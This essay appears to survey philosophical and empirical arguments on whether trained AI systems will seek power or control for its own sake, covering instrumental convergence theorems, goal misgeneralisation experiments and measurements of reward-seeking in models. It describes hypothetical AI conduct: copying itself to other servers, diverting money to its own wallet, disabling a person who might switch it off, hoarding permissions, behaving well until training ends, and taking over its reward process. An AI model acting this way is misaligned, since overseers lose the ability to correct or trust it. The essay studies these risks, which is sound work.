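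One person can have power without taking it from anyone else. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but each would go along with any topping somebody else suggested. Each of them could therefore determine the outcome, which gives each absolute power over the pizza. Tarsney expects that when people want different things and won't defer, gaining power will at least partly mean taking it from others.

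A control drive does not automatically lead to conflict either. An agent can bring about more outcomes if people respond to its messages in ways it can predict and observe, so a control-maximiser might prefer a world with people in it. But it would have no reason to let them make decisions it could not influence, and it would have a reason to stop them if those decisions reduced its control. If it succeeded, humanity's disempowerment would follow fairly directly. With most other final goals, we would have to know much more before drawing that conclusion.

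### Counting possible goals

By swapping rewards between states, we learn about agents we might have built. Thorstad questions whether we learn much about the one we did build. Suppose an agent in the two-room world values shutdown at 3, each spot in the left room at 2, each spot in the right room at 1 and everything else at 0. It will shut itself down. If we swapped the value of shutdown with that of a spot in the right room, we would get an agent that goes right, but the actual agent still has its original values.

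The result would still be worrying if our agent could easily have ended up with the other values. Thorstad thinks this is often implausible. Someone who helps an elderly woman across the street could also have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her. Most ways of reshuffling that person's values for the four outcomes favour a crime, but that does not mean the person nearly became a criminal. Adding more possible crimes to the list would not make the person more dangerous.

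Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a more general version of this complaint in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They were responding to the argument that a trained AI system will probably only pretend to share its developers' goals, because many more goals would lead it to pretend than are goals the developers would want. They answered that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never learn anything general. The great majority of functions that fit a set of training examples give wrong answers on new ones. Yet trained networks regularly give right answers on new examples, because training does not choose among those functions at random. We therefore learn little from the number of possible goals of a given kind until we know which goals training favours.

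One possible answer is that training favours some behaviours but cannot select among the goals behind them. *Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* argues that most very capable systems would earn as much reward as they could during training, whatever their final goals, because doing so would serve those goals. Success at learning general skills would not be much comfort, since training corrects mistakes in skills but would not correct the goals of a system that always behaved well.

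This is a serious reply, but it doesn't restore the counting argument. Even if training rewarded two goals equally, one might be much easier for a network to represent, or much closer to what it had already learned. The post argues that goals formed early may not last, because further training will keep changing how the system thinks. But whatever process produced the later goals would have tendencies of its own, so we couldn't assume that all goals were equally likely, even if training didn't select between them.

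Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some versions of a reward function may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good one. But they add that it may be hard to find versions that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Counting arguments don't support the hypothesis that AI will have a control drive. If a system's final goal were picked at random from all possible goals, control would be one of a vast number of candidates. Tarsney adds that if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, it is as likely to dislike seeking power for its own sake as to like it. The failure of counting arguments would therefore not weaken the argument that AI will want control as an end, but its proponents need to give a specific reason why training would favour control over all the alternatives.

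### The Dreamland problem

Thorstad argues against the counting method by applying it to an example called Dreamland, which replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states. Each state is some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step, but it can never leave the network once it enters. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. The second theorem then implies that entering Dreamland is at least as likely to be optimal as entering either room.

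If this prediction is right, engineers could remove the danger by telling AI systems about Dreamland. If it is wrong, that is probably because a sophisticated agent would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, and so value all the states about equally. Thorstad finds this plausible, but it also undermines the case for shutdown avoidance, which relied on counting states without considering how much the differences between them matter to the agent.

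A defender of instrumental convergence should probably accept that the count was too crude. The defender can reasonably reply that people train AI systems to do things in the outside world, so the resulting goals, however distorted, are likely to concern the outside world, and a thousand ways of counting sheep would all be equally useless for achieving them. But a defender who gives this reply can no longer claim to know nothing about the system's goals.

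A literal control-maximiser would find Dreamland far more attractive, because a Dreamland with ten billion states offers 33 bits of control at every step. It might likewise prefer a warehouse full of computer memory to a seat in government. Thorstad's proposal might therefore work better on a control-maximiser than on the agents it was designed for.

The example, though, assumes that nobody outside can interfere with Dreamland. In reality, as with the warehouse, the agent would want to secure the computers and their electricity and, if its desire for control were unlimited, to add more computers. A learned control drive also might not respond to Dreamland at all. A system that had learned to value passwords, permissions and influence over people might have no interest in sheep, even if a formula gave the sheep a higher score.

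### If desires really were random

Gallow argues that even if AI systems did have random goals, most of the usual convergent instrumental goals would not follow. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and asks what we should expect her to choose if we know nothing about her desires. An earlier draft of the paper, *Instrumental Convergence?*, explains what this ignorance means. We expect no possible world to satisfy Sia better than any other, we think she is as likely to like a world more than expected as to like it less by the same amount, and learning how much she likes one world gives us no information about how much she likes the others.

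On these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. When there are three or more, she can be more likely to choose some than others, but every option has some chance of being chosen. That chance is at least 25 per cent with three options and at least 12.5 per cent with four.

Gallow finds three biases:

1. **Leaving less to chance.** The value to Sia of an option that could lead to many different worlds is an average, and averages tend to be middling. An option that leads to one definite world is more likely to be very good or very bad, so it is more likely to be the best of several. (Gallow derives this bias on the further assumption that the values follow a bell curve.)
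2. **Keeping her present desires.** Suppose that if Sia changed her desires she would later choose B over A. If she prefers B now, the change makes no difference to the outcome, but if she prefers A, it makes the outcome worse. So on the whole she is more likely to avoid the change.
3. **Having more choices later.** Suppose Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and so on for 100 days. Only one plan takes the first prize, and 99 plans wait. If she is equally likely to settle on any plan and stick to it, she has a 99 per cent chance of waiting on the first day.

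None of these is a bias towards survival or resources. Sia could leave more to chance by improving her own intelligence, because she might not know what she would do afterwards. Even a bias towards more choices can be dangerous to her. Suppose she can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she lives, face the same choice again. Most of the plans open to her involve pulling the trigger at least once.

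The most convincing response is that instrumental convergence concerns what the best plans have in common, which comparing two complete plans doesn't reveal. Any two plans may each be as likely as the other to be better, even if nearly all the best plans begin by acquiring better technology. The prize example has this structure. Whether power-seeking benefits overall depends on whether the larger number of plans outweighs the extra uncertainty, which will vary from one decision to another.

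The assumption that how much Sia likes one world is independent of how much she likes others is also unrealistic. An agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will probably like a world with a million and one. If desires follow patterns like this, resources that change many outcomes in the same direction could be much more useful than they are in Gallow's model.

These results do not apply to an agent with a control drive, because we know that one of the things it wants is control, so its desires are not random in the relevant sense. It would treat the one-in-six chance of dying at Russian roulette as a chance of losing all its future control, and would play only if the choices it gained were worth the risk.

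A control-maximiser might also be less attached to its own desires, at least in the short run. Empowerment depends on what an agent could do, so it would stay the same if the agent's goal changed but its abilities did not. Over a longer period, a control-maximiser would have a reason to resist such a change, because an agent that wanted something else might give up control to get it.

### Options that no measure of power can rank

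Tarsney is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence than Thorstad or Gallow, but identifies a different limit to it. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, an agent faces a series of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. The agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for those outcomes. If one position allows everything a second allows and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends what the agent can do in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

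Real choices are rarely so clear-cut, because most actions close off some possibilities and open others. Tarsney proves that when we know so little about agents' goals, no complete ranking of positions by power could predict their choices.

The proof uses two kinds of influence over a lottery. With ten possible outcomes, it works as follows:

- **A veto** lets the agent rule out one outcome, and the other nine are then equally likely.
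- **A boost** lets the agent raise the chance of one outcome to 25 per cent, and the other nine share the rest equally.

An agent that is happy with everything except one terrible outcome prefers the veto, which rules that outcome out. The boost would leave about an 8 per cent chance of it. An agent that wants only one of the ten outcomes prefers the boost, because it gets that outcome 25 per cent of the time, instead of 11 per cent with the veto. Asking which option gives more power does not help us predict the choice unless we know what the agent wants.

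The proof is sound, but Tarsney describes a case where the limit matters less. Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any other position for every agent that maximises expected value. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. So if future AI systems have a good chance of gaining that much power, we can predict that most of them will be tempted to seek it, unless they would lose a lot by trying or already expect to do very well without it. If they live among many rivals of similar strength, as people do now, instrumental convergence may be of little use in predicting their behaviour.

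The ranking problem disappears for a control-maximiser, because we know its goal. If it can observe the outcome of the lottery, the veto gives it 0.152 bits of empowerment and the boost gives it 0.133, so it would choose the veto. The empowerment formula ranks every pair of options this way once we fix the agent's sensors and how far ahead it looks. An agent with a control drive among other motives is harder to predict, because we would need to know what else it wants and whether the kind of control it has learned to value resembles the formula.

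### Modest goals

Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that many goals do not call for much power. The argument rests on what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. Sharadin compares each action with a particular alternative to judge whether it makes success more likely. That alternative cannot always be doing nothing. Suppose a job applicant will be hired only if they do nothing further. Doing nothing promotes their goal, but it cannot make success more likely than doing nothing would.

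The danger then depends on the alternative to seeking extreme resources. Seeking extreme resources instead of none would promote almost any goal, but this is alarming only if an AI system has no third option, and Sharadin suggests that we could provide one by giving AI systems a basic income. Seeking extreme resources instead of moderate ones would be alarming, but many goals give no reason to do it. For example, a person buying a stick of gum at the corner shop is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million, and extreme wealth would be worse than moderate wealth for someone who wants to be middle class.

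On a rival account of promotion, an action promotes a goal if it makes the world more like the one the goal describes. Sharadin argues that this account does not support instrumental convergence any better, because giving the buyer an extra dollar does not make the world more like one in which they have the gum.

A defender can reply that a planning agent does not need a theory of promotion. It compares the expected results of all its options and picks the best, and a capable system would often be able to choose between moderate and extreme resources. It would have reason to choose the extreme only if the extra resources improved the expected result. If an agent is already 99 per cent sure of achieving a limited goal, more resources can raise that probability by at most one percentage point. Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips would pursue even that gain, but only if it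 did not have to give up anything it cared about.

Time limits have a similar effect. Gallow's example is an agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Developing advanced technology first would keep you waiting, so it would be irrational. The defender's best answer is that companies will also want systems that pursue large, long-term goals, such as running a business for years. This is a plausible prediction about what people will build, but it does not follow from the nature of goals in general.

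Sharadin makes an exception for goals that themselves involve extreme resources, and an unlimited desire for control is such a goal. An agent with this desire gets more of what it wants whenever it gains control, however small its other tasks are. If it were sent to buy milk, it might deliver the milk and still keep any access to the shop it had gained along the way.

Sharadin's last argument still applies to a control-maximiser. Even if having extreme resources is better than having moderate ones, trying to get them can be worse, because the attempt is harder and can fail disastrously. Suppose a control-maximiser has 20 bits of control and could make a bid for 40, with a 40 per cent chance of success and nothing left if it fails. The bid would yield 16 bits on average, less than the 20 the agent already has, so the agent should wait for a better opportunity.

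A control drive can also be limited in scope. A system might value control only over the files in its current project, or only until the end of a conversation, and have no reason to extend its influence further. Training only on short tasks might produce a drive with such a short time horizon.

Rules limit both kinds of agent in much the same way. Tarsney notes that an agent might have an aversion to seeking power that outweighs any benefit power would bring, so even the most useful kind of power would not be certain to tempt it. A firm rule against using access that nobody has granted would restrain an agent whether it wanted the access for a task or for its own sake. But an agent with a control drive always has some reason to look for gaps in the rule, while an agent with a task has one only when the task calls for more access.

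## How training could turn a means into an end

Anyone who expects AI systems to want control for its own sake has to explain where that desire would come from. The usual explanation is that control is useful, so a system that repeatedly gains it to achieve other goals may come to value control itself, as some people do with money.

### Means that become ends

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill wrote that people at first want money only for what it buys. But they come to associate it with the pleasures it brings, and some end up wanting to possess it more than to spend it. Mill thought the desire for power could grow in the same way.

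In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport used the term "functional autonomy" for motives that outlive their original purpose. One of his examples was a sailor who went to sea to earn a living, later became a rich banker, and still longs for the sea.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to AI in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, calling it "intrinsification". They compare human learning with reinforcement learning, in which an AI system attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If some condition often accompanies success, the system might start to seek that condition for its own sake. A system's goals can drift this way only while it is still learning, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect future systems to keep learning after release.

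The comparison with people works best for training methods in which the system also learns to predict its future reward. If gaining access to a database has usually led to success, the prediction rises as soon as the system gets access, and training then strengthens the actions that led to it. This prediction corresponds to Mill's association. But training keeps correcting the prediction against the actual reward, and a miser's attachment to money gets no comparable correction.

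Richard Ngo uses the term "convergent final goals" for widely useful means, such as resources or knowledge, that an agent has come to want for their own sake. He thinks an AI system's final goals will probably relate to what training rewarded, which is likely to include curiosity, gaining access to tools and stockpiling resources. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) makes the more cautious claim that training could consistently reinforce the goal of acquiring resources, because many real-world tasks require them. The paper compares this goal with the human desire for social approval, which evolved because approval was associated with reproductive success.

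### Turner's six premises

Alexander Turner, who led the work on POWER, set out the argument step by step in *Intrinsic Power-Seeking* (2024):

1. People will set up AI systems to complete tasks autonomously and reliably.
2. This will reinforce behaviours that complete tasks reliably, and the behaviours will generalise.
3. Many tasks involve seeking power.
4. The AI will complete these tasks by seeking power.
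5. Training will therefore repeatedly reinforce the AI's power-seeking actions.
6. The parts of the network that training strengthens will probably prioritise gaining power for the AI's own sake, and not just for the user's benefit.

Turner concludes that the AI will probably seek power for itself when it can.

Premise 1 describes what AI companies already do. The part of Premise 2 about reinforcement is also fairly safe to assume, but it is harder to predict how behaviours generalise.

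Premise 3 depends on what counts as power. Many office tasks involve getting files, permissions, money or computing time, but training tasks may not. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) describes a hypothetical future system called Agent-3, which can do weeks of research engineering on its own, but most of its training consists of much shorter tasks, such as mathematics puzzles and coding challenges. Solving a mathematics puzzle doesn't involve acquiring any of these resources. The premise would be more plausible if companies trained AI systems to manage budgets or run businesses.

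Under premise 4, the AI must also find the power-seeking solution during training. It might not find it if the task has an easier solution, or if the developers have blocked its access to everything it doesn't need.

Premise 5 follows from the earlier ones, and experiments support the mechanism behind it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained small language models with rewards that depended on the hidden quality of their actions. The experimenters also gave some actions a trait that the reward function ignored, and varied how strongly it correlated with quality. During training, traits became more common if they correlated with high quality and rarer if they correlated with poor quality.

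The paper tracks these changes with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. If we ignore changes that selection doesn't explain, the equation is

change in how common a trait is = covariance of the trait with success ÷ average success

Suppose an AI asks for extra permissions in half its attempts at a task, and succeeds 60 per cent of the time when it asks and 40 per cent when it doesn't. Assume also that training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its success. The covariance between asking and success is 0.05 and average success is 0.5, so the share of attempts in which the AI asks rises by 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, from 50 to 60 per cent, even if nobody rewards the asking itself.

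### Power for the task or power for its own sake

The argument is weakest at Premise 6. Suppose an AI requests access to a company's database, completes its analysis and earns a high score. Turner contrasts two possible motives for the request: gaining power for itself, and gaining power temporarily to complete the task. Either motive would have led to the same request and score, so training could strengthen either or both.

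The broader motive may be simpler, which is one reason to expect it. An AI that seeks access only when a task requires it has to work out what the task requires. Ngo and colleagues mention that goals with fewer restrictions may be easier for networks to represent. For instance, "follow instructions" could be simpler than "follow instructions in English". Similarly, "get access" could be simpler than "get access if the task needs it, and give it back afterwards".

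But this doesn't fully support Turner's conclusion. Getting access whenever possible is different from getting it at the user's expense. When an AI manages a project's budget in training, it presumably scores well if it spends the money on the project and badly if it moves the money to its own account. Training does reinforce having access that the AI itself can use, because a password it can't use won't help it finish a task. A desire to be able to do more is therefore easier to explain than a desire to take power away from people.

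Turner describes a weak and a strong version of the drive:

- **The weak version** is annoying and wasteful. The AI reserves more computing power than its experiments need, "just in case", and negotiates so aggressively that it ruins business relationships. When it earns money online for its user, it puts a little into its own Bitcoin wallet.
- **The strong version** is dangerous. The AI copies itself to another group of computers in case something happens to the original. It may explain that its current set-up is vulnerable, and that a backup will help it serve the user.

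Turner regards the weak version as more of a statistical bias, since most of the decisions, though not the Bitcoin wallet, could be innocent mistakes. The six premises explain this version quite well, because buying slightly too much computing power is a small extension of buying enough. The strong version requires a much larger step, from habits that training rewarded to an action it may never have rewarded.

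Turner explains that step by something like motivated reasoning in people. The AI might care about its user and sincerely believe it is acting in the user's interest, yet keep finding reasons to acquire more power. It would not need a secret long-term plan. This is coherent, but the premises don't show that it is likely.

Turner also compares the drive with sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Training rewards answers that people approve of, and chatbots learn to echo users' beliefs as well as answer their questions. The comparison supports the general idea that training can strengthen tendencies developers didn't intend. But flattery can raise an answer's rating even when the question doesn't call for it, while access that an AI never uses will not normally raise its score.

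If both motives produce the same actions, scoring the actions more carefully won't distinguish them. Turner therefore hopes for a form of training that responds to activity inside the network. In a comment on the post, Gwern Branwen doubted that there were two distinct motives.

### Keys and chests

An experiment from 2022 shows how a useful means can replace the intended goal. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a simple game with keys and chests. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest took one key to open. During training there were more chests than keys, so every key was worth having. In the test there were more keys than chests. The agent kept collecting keys very competently, although most of them were now useless.

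This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, which means learning a goal that fits the training tasks but differs from the intended goal in new situations. The agent was still competent enough to find its way to the keys, but it behaved as if keys were part of its goal.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of the game that shows why training may fail to separate the two goals. A game ends when the agent has opened as many chests as the keys allow, or after 128 steps. The table is based on the assumptions that the agent can reach everything and that an agent that values both keys and chests gives each one point.

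| Level | Chests it can open | Keys it needs | Points if it takes only the keys it needs | Points if it takes every key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 3 | 3 | 6 | 13 |

On the first level, wanting keys for their own sake makes little difference. The agent may pick them up slightly too early, but it has to collect all three anyway. On the second level, an agent that wants keys for their own sake will put off opening the last chest to make long detours for seven keys it can't use. Training only on levels like the first does almost nothing to favor one goal over the other.

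The obvious remedy is to include levels like the second in training. A similar remedy has worked in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent should collect a coin. The coin is normally at the far right of the level, and agents trained this way learn to run to the right-hand end, typically ignoring the coin when it is elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated this result and then varied the coin's position during training. When the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, the agent learned to find it anywhere in the level.

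The keys and chests experiment therefore supports the claim that a means can become an end, at least when the means is scarce throughout training. It doesn't show how often this would happen to a system trained on thousands of tasks, some of which offer more resources than the system can use. The agent may also have learned only to turn towards the nearest key, which would not lead it to look for new ways of getting keys. Later work on larger models has mostly looked for a different unintended goal, getting a high score.

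### Training pays for results

Sceptics can object that training would remove a desire for control that an agent doesn't use, because gaining that control takes time and effort that could have gone into the task. An agent that sought only the control it needed would score better, so training should favour it.

The strength of this pressure depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose getting extra access raises an agent's chance of success on some tasks from 40 to 60 per cent. On the other tasks the access is useless, and the time spent getting it lowers the chance of success from 50 to 45 per cent.

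| Agent's habit | Average success if 80% of tasks need access | Average success if 20% of tasks need access |
|---|---|---|
| Never gets extra access | 42% | 48% |
| Always gets extra access | 57% | 48% |
| Gets it only when the task needs it | 58% | 52% |

When most tasks need the access, an agent that always gets it does much better than one that never gets it. Being selective adds only one more percentage point, so training might take a long time to make the agent selective. When few tasks need the access, always getting it has no overall advantage over never getting it, and being selective gains four points. If unneeded access carried no penalty, training would put no pressure on the agent to drop the habit. Developers could strengthen that pressure by penalizing agents for permissions they don't use.

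Evidence from language models suggests that the pressure works, but only under certain conditions. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes games in which a familiar action, using a key, usually works, but switching to a hammer is sometimes better. Through reinforcement learning, the models learned to use whichever tool was better, even though most of the successful games involved the key. When one in 23 of the decisions they first learned from showed the switch, the models learned to switch in nine out of ten runs in one set-up, and training closed 83 per cent of the gap to the best possible policy.

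When the switch was rarer than that, training made the models rely even more on the key and left them worse off than no training at all. An indiscriminate habit of seeking control could become entrenched in the same way, because an AI that almost always acquires spare permissions would rarely discover that it can do better without them.

As Ngo and colleagues point out, an AI that understood its situation might also change its behaviour without changing its goals, because high scores make people more likely to trust it and less likely to alter those goals. An agent that wanted control might therefore avoid seeking idle control until training was over. This could preserve a desire for control that had already formed in an agent able to plan that far ahead, but it doesn't explain how the desire would form.

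The idle-control objection is probably the most serious one to Turner's argument. A blanket desire for control is unlikely to survive in areas where seeking control often wastes effort during training, though it could persist where spare control takes little effort to get or is nearly always useful. The objection does not affect the argument from power as a means. This kind of training should produce an agent that seeks power exactly when it helps, and such an agent could still seek a great deal of power for a sufficiently ambitious goal.

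### Why control and not some other proxy?

A proxy here is anything that tends to go with high reward in training but isn't what the developers want. Kokotajlo treats convergent final goals as a special case of proxies. Learning important things is often useful, so an AI might develop curiosity. Resources are often useful, so it might develop a drive to accumulate them. It might also develop a form of boredom, because an agent that keeps repeating itself is often stuck.

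The forecast also suggests that an AI that learned by playing thousands of computer games with score counters might come to like making such numbers go up. Someone could then distract it from its work by adding a score counter to its messaging program.

Kokotajlo mentions the objection that convergent goals are quite specific compared with the other proxies an AI could learn. Training might lead an AI to value rising counters, successful tests, tidy files or countless other things. The developers' intended goals also correlate with high reward, so the AI might learn those instead.

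Counting the alternatives doesn't settle this, for the same reason that counting possible goals doesn't show that AI will be dangerous. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* offers a more useful approach, which is to consider both how strongly training selects for a pattern of thought and how likely the pattern was to begin with. Training selects for valuing control more strongly than for most proxies. Valuing score counters is useful only in tasks that have them, whereas access and resources help with many kinds of task. But training selects even more strongly for wanting to finish the task, because that helps with every task, including those where there is nothing to acquire.

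Training can favour a slightly less useful pattern if that pattern was more likely to begin with. Kokotajlo describes a small network that learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right. When the experimenters moved the cheese, the network went past it towards the top-right corner. Reaching the cheese and reaching the corner had worked equally well as goals in training, but for some reason the corner was easier to learn. We don't know whether control is a similarly easy goal for a large network to learn. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about people who wanted power, but also about people who did their jobs.

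Kokotajlo and two colleagues each estimated the chance that various kinds of goal would feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour. Their estimates for proxies and convergent goals together were 50, 80 and 50 per cent. Because this category would also include an AI that loved score counters, the figures don't measure how likely a control drive is. The estimates for different kinds of goal can add up to more than 100 per cent, since an AI may have several. All three said they were extremely uncertain.

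So the objection makes a control drive less likely, but the probability is still not negligible. The objection barely weakens the argument from instrumental convergence, which depends on the winning proxy being a goal that more power would serve. The proxy doesn't have to be power itself. For example, an AI that wanted counters to go up might want more computers to put counters on.

### Habits that stay in their context

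Even if an AI learned to collect permissions in software projects, it might not seek influence over people or try to copy itself, because a habit can stay tied to the situations in which it formed. Allport's banker, for example, misses the sea but presumably doesn't bring a sailor's habits to the bank.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* compares two results that show how hard this is to predict. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained an AI to write insecure computer code, and it became immoral in general. For example, it recommended that a bored user try taking expired medicines. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of the company's model Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which encouraged cheating. It cheated enthusiastically on graded tasks, but behaved no worse than the ordinary model on tests unrelated to hacking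 or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot and refused to escape onto the internet.

However, the researchers could get the cheating model to do things it had refused to do by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible. The habit was limited to one context, but other people could extend that context to new tasks. Similarly, a control drive that was active only in, say, network administration might reappear wherever an AI came to see its task as administering a network.

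This objection also weakens the argument from power as a means, much as time limits on a goal do. An AI that cares about its goal only during a particular kind of task could still seek power during that task, which might cause trouble if the task lasted for months.

### Does varied training favour control or reward?

Training on many different tasks should weaken habits that help with only a few of them and strengthen anything that helps with nearly all of them. That could include seeking control and seeking reward.

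Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied the second possibility in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it forms beliefs about its grader, the process that scores its work, and acts on those beliefs. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model trying to please the grader behaves like one trying to help the user whenever the grader rewards helpfulness.

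Their method was to change what a model believed:

1. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader rewards completing tasks, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed.
2. They trained one copy of the model on each set. The documents describe only what the grader and the leadership prefer, so the models can't simply imitate an AI in the text.
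3. They gave both copies a task in which the model had to break an explicit promise of honesty to finish the job, and compared how often each copy broke it.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that involved no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
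|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The influence of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues found the same upward trend on average across 14 coding evaluations, where the preferences concerned harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The trend varied in strength between evaluations, and they stress that a model may seek reward in some contexts and not in others.

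*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many respects, so this doesn't refute the result for o3, but it does show that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model seek reward strongly enough for this method to detect.

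*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, may help explain why more training would push a model in this direction. It presents a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. According to the framework, more varied training with the same amount of computing power favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

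Suppose a million training attempts are spread evenly over either 10 or 1,000 kinds of task. A trick that works for only one kind can be practised 100,000 times in the first case but only 1,000 times in the second, while a strategy that works for every kind can be practised a million times in either case. Variety therefore gives general strategies an advantage while specialised skills are still developing. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is diverse enough.

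Variety in training tasks also favours traits and skills other than reward-seeking. In a comment on *Physics of RL*, a reader pointed out that arithmetic generalises well too, though it isn't a way of seeking reward. The same is true of understanding instructions and checking one's own work. Variety would also favour a desire for control if enough of the tasks offered useful things to control.

But varied training should favour wanting reward over wanting control as an end. Control helps with some tasks, does nothing for others and gets in the way of a few, while correctly predicting what the grader wants helps with all of them. When an agent can either gain control it doesn't need or earn a higher score, training by definition favours the higher score. Training might not favour wanting reward if the agent learned to value control before it knew much about graders, or if the graders were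 too hard to predict.

Other researchers also expect reward-seeking to be common. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argued that current training methods produce models that seek high scores, and that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues put the chances of reward or reinforcement featuring prominently at only 50, 5 and 20 per cent. The results for o3 are a good reason to raise the two lower figures.

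A model that seeks reward could still have a control drive, because Højmark and colleagues' test doesn't show why a model tries to please the grader. They distinguish seeking approval as an end from seeking it as a means of avoiding modification, keeping options open or gaining influence later. An agent with a control drive could seek approval as a means. Nothing in their results suggests that o3 had such a drive, but an agent that had one and understood its training might behave as o3 did on the test.

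Even a model that wanted only reward could seek power as a means of getting it. Højmark and colleagues mention that, in the extreme case, it might try to take over the process that assigns the reward. So if varied training does produce reward-seekers instead of agents that value control for its own sake, the argument from power as a means would still apply, with reward as the specific final goal.

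### A drive among other motives

A system trained on many tasks will probably have several motives. Ngo and colleagues expect a mix of intended and unintended goals, which might interact in new situations much as conflicting drives do in people. Ordinary training is therefore unlikely to produce a control-maximiser.

How much the other motives restrain a control drive depends on how the AI combines them. Kokotajlo distinguishes two ways:

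- **A weighted compromise** balances the goals against each other all the time. An AI of this kind would give up a little efficiency to gain a lot of access, but would not ruin a user's project for it.
- **An if-else compromise** follows one goal in some circumstances and another in the rest. An AI of this kind might obey every explicit rule about permissions and collect as many as possible wherever the rules were silent.

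Kokotajlo and colleagues gave estimates of 80, 90 and 80 per cent for the chance that if-else compromises would feature prominently in Agent-3, and 40, 90 and 80 per cent for weighted compromises. Kokotajlo compares an if-else compromise to a company with a noble mission. The company does what the mission clearly requires and avoids what the mission clearly rules out, but in debatable cases it chooses the most profitable option.

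An if-else mixture offers less protection than it seems to, because the other motives may have no influence once the condition for the control drive is met. The AI could then behave almost like a control-maximiser. The danger would depend on how often the condition was met and how much the AI could gain before circumstances changed.

An AI with a mixture of goals would still have reason to seek power as a means if at least one goal is large enough to make a lot of power worth having and the AI's other values don't outweigh that goal.

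## Objections from missing instincts, good understanding and the cost of taking power

A common objection to the idea of power-seeking AI is that machines have no instincts. People want to dominate one another because of how they evolved, and AI systems did not evolve.

In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that the fear of an AI takeover confuses intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, but it doesn't supply the goal. In humans it comes with a desire to beat rivals and amass resources, because natural selection is a competition. A designed system could instead resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for humans to eat.

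In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun also used other animals to argue that intelligence no more creates an urge to dominate than horns do. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups with no clear dominance hierarchy. The males often fight, because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans are also intelligent, but they live mostly alone and the females do not seek dominance.

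The critics are right that being clever is different from wanting power, and Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies the same. But the argument from power as a means does not depend on machines having an urge for power.

### The coffee robot

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this point to LeCun and Zador in an online exchange, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019). Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is a small chance that a person will switch the robot off on the way, but the robot has a button that disables the person first. Say the chance is one in 1,000. The robot then succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time if it leaves the button alone, and every time if it presses it. Because only the coffee earns a reward, the robot presses the button, and it needs no survival instinct or desire for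 power to do so.

Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. In the example, pressing the button would no longer be the best choice if there were more than a one in 1,000 chance that somebody would stop the robot in response. LeCun added that only a very foolish designer would build a powerful machine without safeguards in its objective. Russell answered that companies had already given powerful systems the wrong objective, citing LeCun's remark that Facebook used to maximise clicks and later stopped.

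Russell's example proves that a machine can have a reason to protect itself without any instinct to do so. It doesn't show how often real machines will have such a reason, which depends on the risks Zador mentioned and on how good the safeguards are.

The example also doesn't support the argument that AI will want control as an end, because it gives no reason to think a robot would come to value its existence, or control, for its own sake. Pinker, Zador and LeCun say machines lack motives such as a drive for control.

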